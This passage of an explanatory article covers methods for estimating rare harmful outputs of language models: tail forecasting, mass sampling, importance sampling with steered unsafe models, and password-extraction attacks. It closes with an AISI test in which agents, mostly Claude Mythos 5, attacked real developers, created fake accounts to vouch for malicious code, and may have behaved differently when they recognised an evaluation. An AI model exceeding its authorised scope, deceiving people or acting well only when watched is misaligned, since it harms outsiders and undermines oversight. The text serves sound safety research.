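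The size of this bias depends on how far the forecast extrapolates. Suppose the scores have an exactly exponential tail with a scale of one unit, and the deployment is 100 times larger than the test set. The highest score in the deployment is then on average 5.2 units above the score that one query in a test set is expected to exceed, while the forecast averages 6.7 units above it. This bias partly offsets another problem. The method forecasts the score that one query in n exceeds, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one of n queries will exceed it, so without the bias the forecast would be too low more often than not.

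The bias gives no protection if the tests miss a whole category of failure. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a type that is far more dangerous than the rest. A test set of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain some. The forecaster then fits a line using only ordinary queries, so the forecast leaves out the dangerous type. The ten highest scores may still lie perfectly on the line, so a good fit is no evidence that the forecast is right.

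Schwarzer and Niekum also looked at tails in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, using a small Qwen model to calculate some of the scores. They extrapolated from 5,000 conversations to 50,000. The forecasts were too high for a score that measures toxic language, by about three times the built-in bias, and too low for the total improbability of a text according to the model. Because the method can err in opposite directions on the same collection, a correction that works for one measure may make another worse.

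Researchers have proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned it to reduce the gap between the forecast from a small set of queries and the result on a larger set. At first this often made models predictable by making them worse, because riskier answers to many test queries can also close the gap. They therefore blocked any change that would close the gap by increasing a query's risk.

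In the main experiment, a model with 0.6 billion weights had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model by a search program. After fine-tuning, the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't trained with, and the worst prompts had almost no chance of extracting the password. In three runs with an 8-billion-weight model, the error fell by a factor of only about 1.4, largely because it was smaller to begin with.

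The fine-tuning data included the same kinds of attack as the test. A developer could use the method to make a known type of rare failure less dangerous, but the experiment doesn't show that it works on types nobody has thought of.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Measuring a low elicitation probability takes many runs. To estimate a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 30%, a tester has to run the model about 100,000 times on a single query. Most safety tests record only one or a few answers per query.

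Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much this can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks its most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

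| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers at random, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer. The differences between the models suggest that such random errors can't explain the whole result, but they could matter a lot for the rarest cases.

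Wording also had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the riskiest paraphrase it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Paraphrasing had barely changed how often models solved Golsefid's primary-school maths problems, so a model whose usual behaviour is stable can still be very sensitive to wording in its rare behaviour.

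### Cheaper estimates of rare outputs

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways to estimate the probability of rare model outputs without brute force. They estimated how often small transformers would give a particular token the highest probability on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. The most accurate approach was importance sampling, which makes the rare event happen more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Researchers have since applied the same idea to whole answers from larger models.

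Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample answers x from the unsafe version and give each harmful one a weight,

w(x) = (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version).

The sum of these weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each one. Each weight is then 1/5,000, and the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

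In practice, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the unsafe version with the original, or let the unsafe version write only the first part of an answer. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests. The method gave similar estimates to brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

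The researchers checked the results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful answers in those samples. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, and nobody has confirmed those by sampling. The method also needs the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers from models that don't write out a chain of thought.

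*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) reports a larger gain on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. It also uses a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but blends it with the original in varying proportions. For example, a blend that is 60% original might comply with a certain request 10% of the time, and one that is 70% original might comply 1% of the time. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share rises, so extending the line in this example gives an estimated rate of one in 100,000 for the original model. Both models have to run for every token of a blended answer, but the method avoids sampling hundreds of thousands of answers from the original.

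Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that the method can find the riskier requests with fewer runs, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so the estimated rates may still be inaccurate. In their tests, the method also clearly beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe model, without the blending that Angell and colleagues use to make it more accurate.

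Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed much further in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by adapting methods that physicists use to simulate unlikely events. With 8 million generated texts, they studied outputs that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion. Plain sampling would need about 12 million times as many texts to produce one such output on average. Their method runs a chain of samples that favours texts with more extreme scores, then corrects for this bias. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories.

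Readability suits this approach because it changes gradually, so the chain can move from a slightly odd text to a very odd one. It would have no such gradual path to a harmful behaviour that appears only after an exact password. The gains of 10, 30 and 12 million times can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different models, outputs and standards of success.

Schwarzer and Niekum describe a general weakness of importance sampling. The altered model has to produce every kind of failure that the original can produce, and building such a model usually requires already knowing those failures. Testers can use a version that no longer refuses requests to estimate how often refusals break down, but they may learn nothing from it about an agent that quietly deletes a file. ARC's mechanistic estimation is meant to avoid sampling, but so far it works well only on random networks.

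When the request and the type of harm are known, the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed, which these methods reduce. Testers also have to know what people will ask. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups contained versions of the same questions, whereas real users will ask about things that no one put in the test set.

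### Surprising behaviour that wasn't rare

Some behaviour surprises testers even though it is common under the right conditions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had attacked real people and organisations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and that in ten runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

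In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. The agent set up fake accounts and used one to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. A person spotted the malicious code, and the project didn't accept it. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real harm.

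AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe. Yet if the behaviour occurs in 8% of runs, 35 independent runs would have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. It was unexpected because nobody had run this combination of models, task and internet access often enough, even though doing so was feasible.

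The 8% is an average over very different models. Five of the seven took no unauthorised action. GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, which can account for at most two of the ten runs, so Mythos 5 must account for at least eight. If each model had the same number of runs, about 17, Mythos 5 would have taken unauthorised action in roughly half of its runs.

Treating the 122 runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, but that interval is too narrow, partly because some runs affected others. One agent left login details in public, and agents in later runs found and used them.

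The rate also can't be applied directly to ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately set up permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online. The agents' task was to break into computer systems. The chance that a chatbot asked to rewrite a letter will create fake accounts and attack someone is far less than 8%.

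To estimate from the test how often attacks would happen in use, a forecaster would have to know how often similar conditions occur. Suppose one task in a million involves an agent with a hacking assignment, internet access and no effective filters, and 8% of those agents attack an outsider. At a billion tasks a day, that would be 80 attacks a day from this source alone. The AISI test helps estimate the 8%, but it provides no evidence about how common such tasks are. Nor is the 8% an upper limit, since a malicious user could create conditions in which attacks are more likely.

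Agents' beliefs about whether they are being tested also make test results harder to interpret. One Mythos 5 agent wrote that GitHub, the site it was using, was probably real, but it seems to have decided that the developers there were still part of the exercise. If so, believing it was in a test made its behaviour worse, and it might have left the developers alone in ordinary work.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation. Good behaviour that comes from training should carry over to similar work outside the test, but models that behaved well because they recognised the evaluation may stop once they believe the work is real. More runs without bad behaviour wouldn't settle which explanation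 is right if the models can recognise the test.
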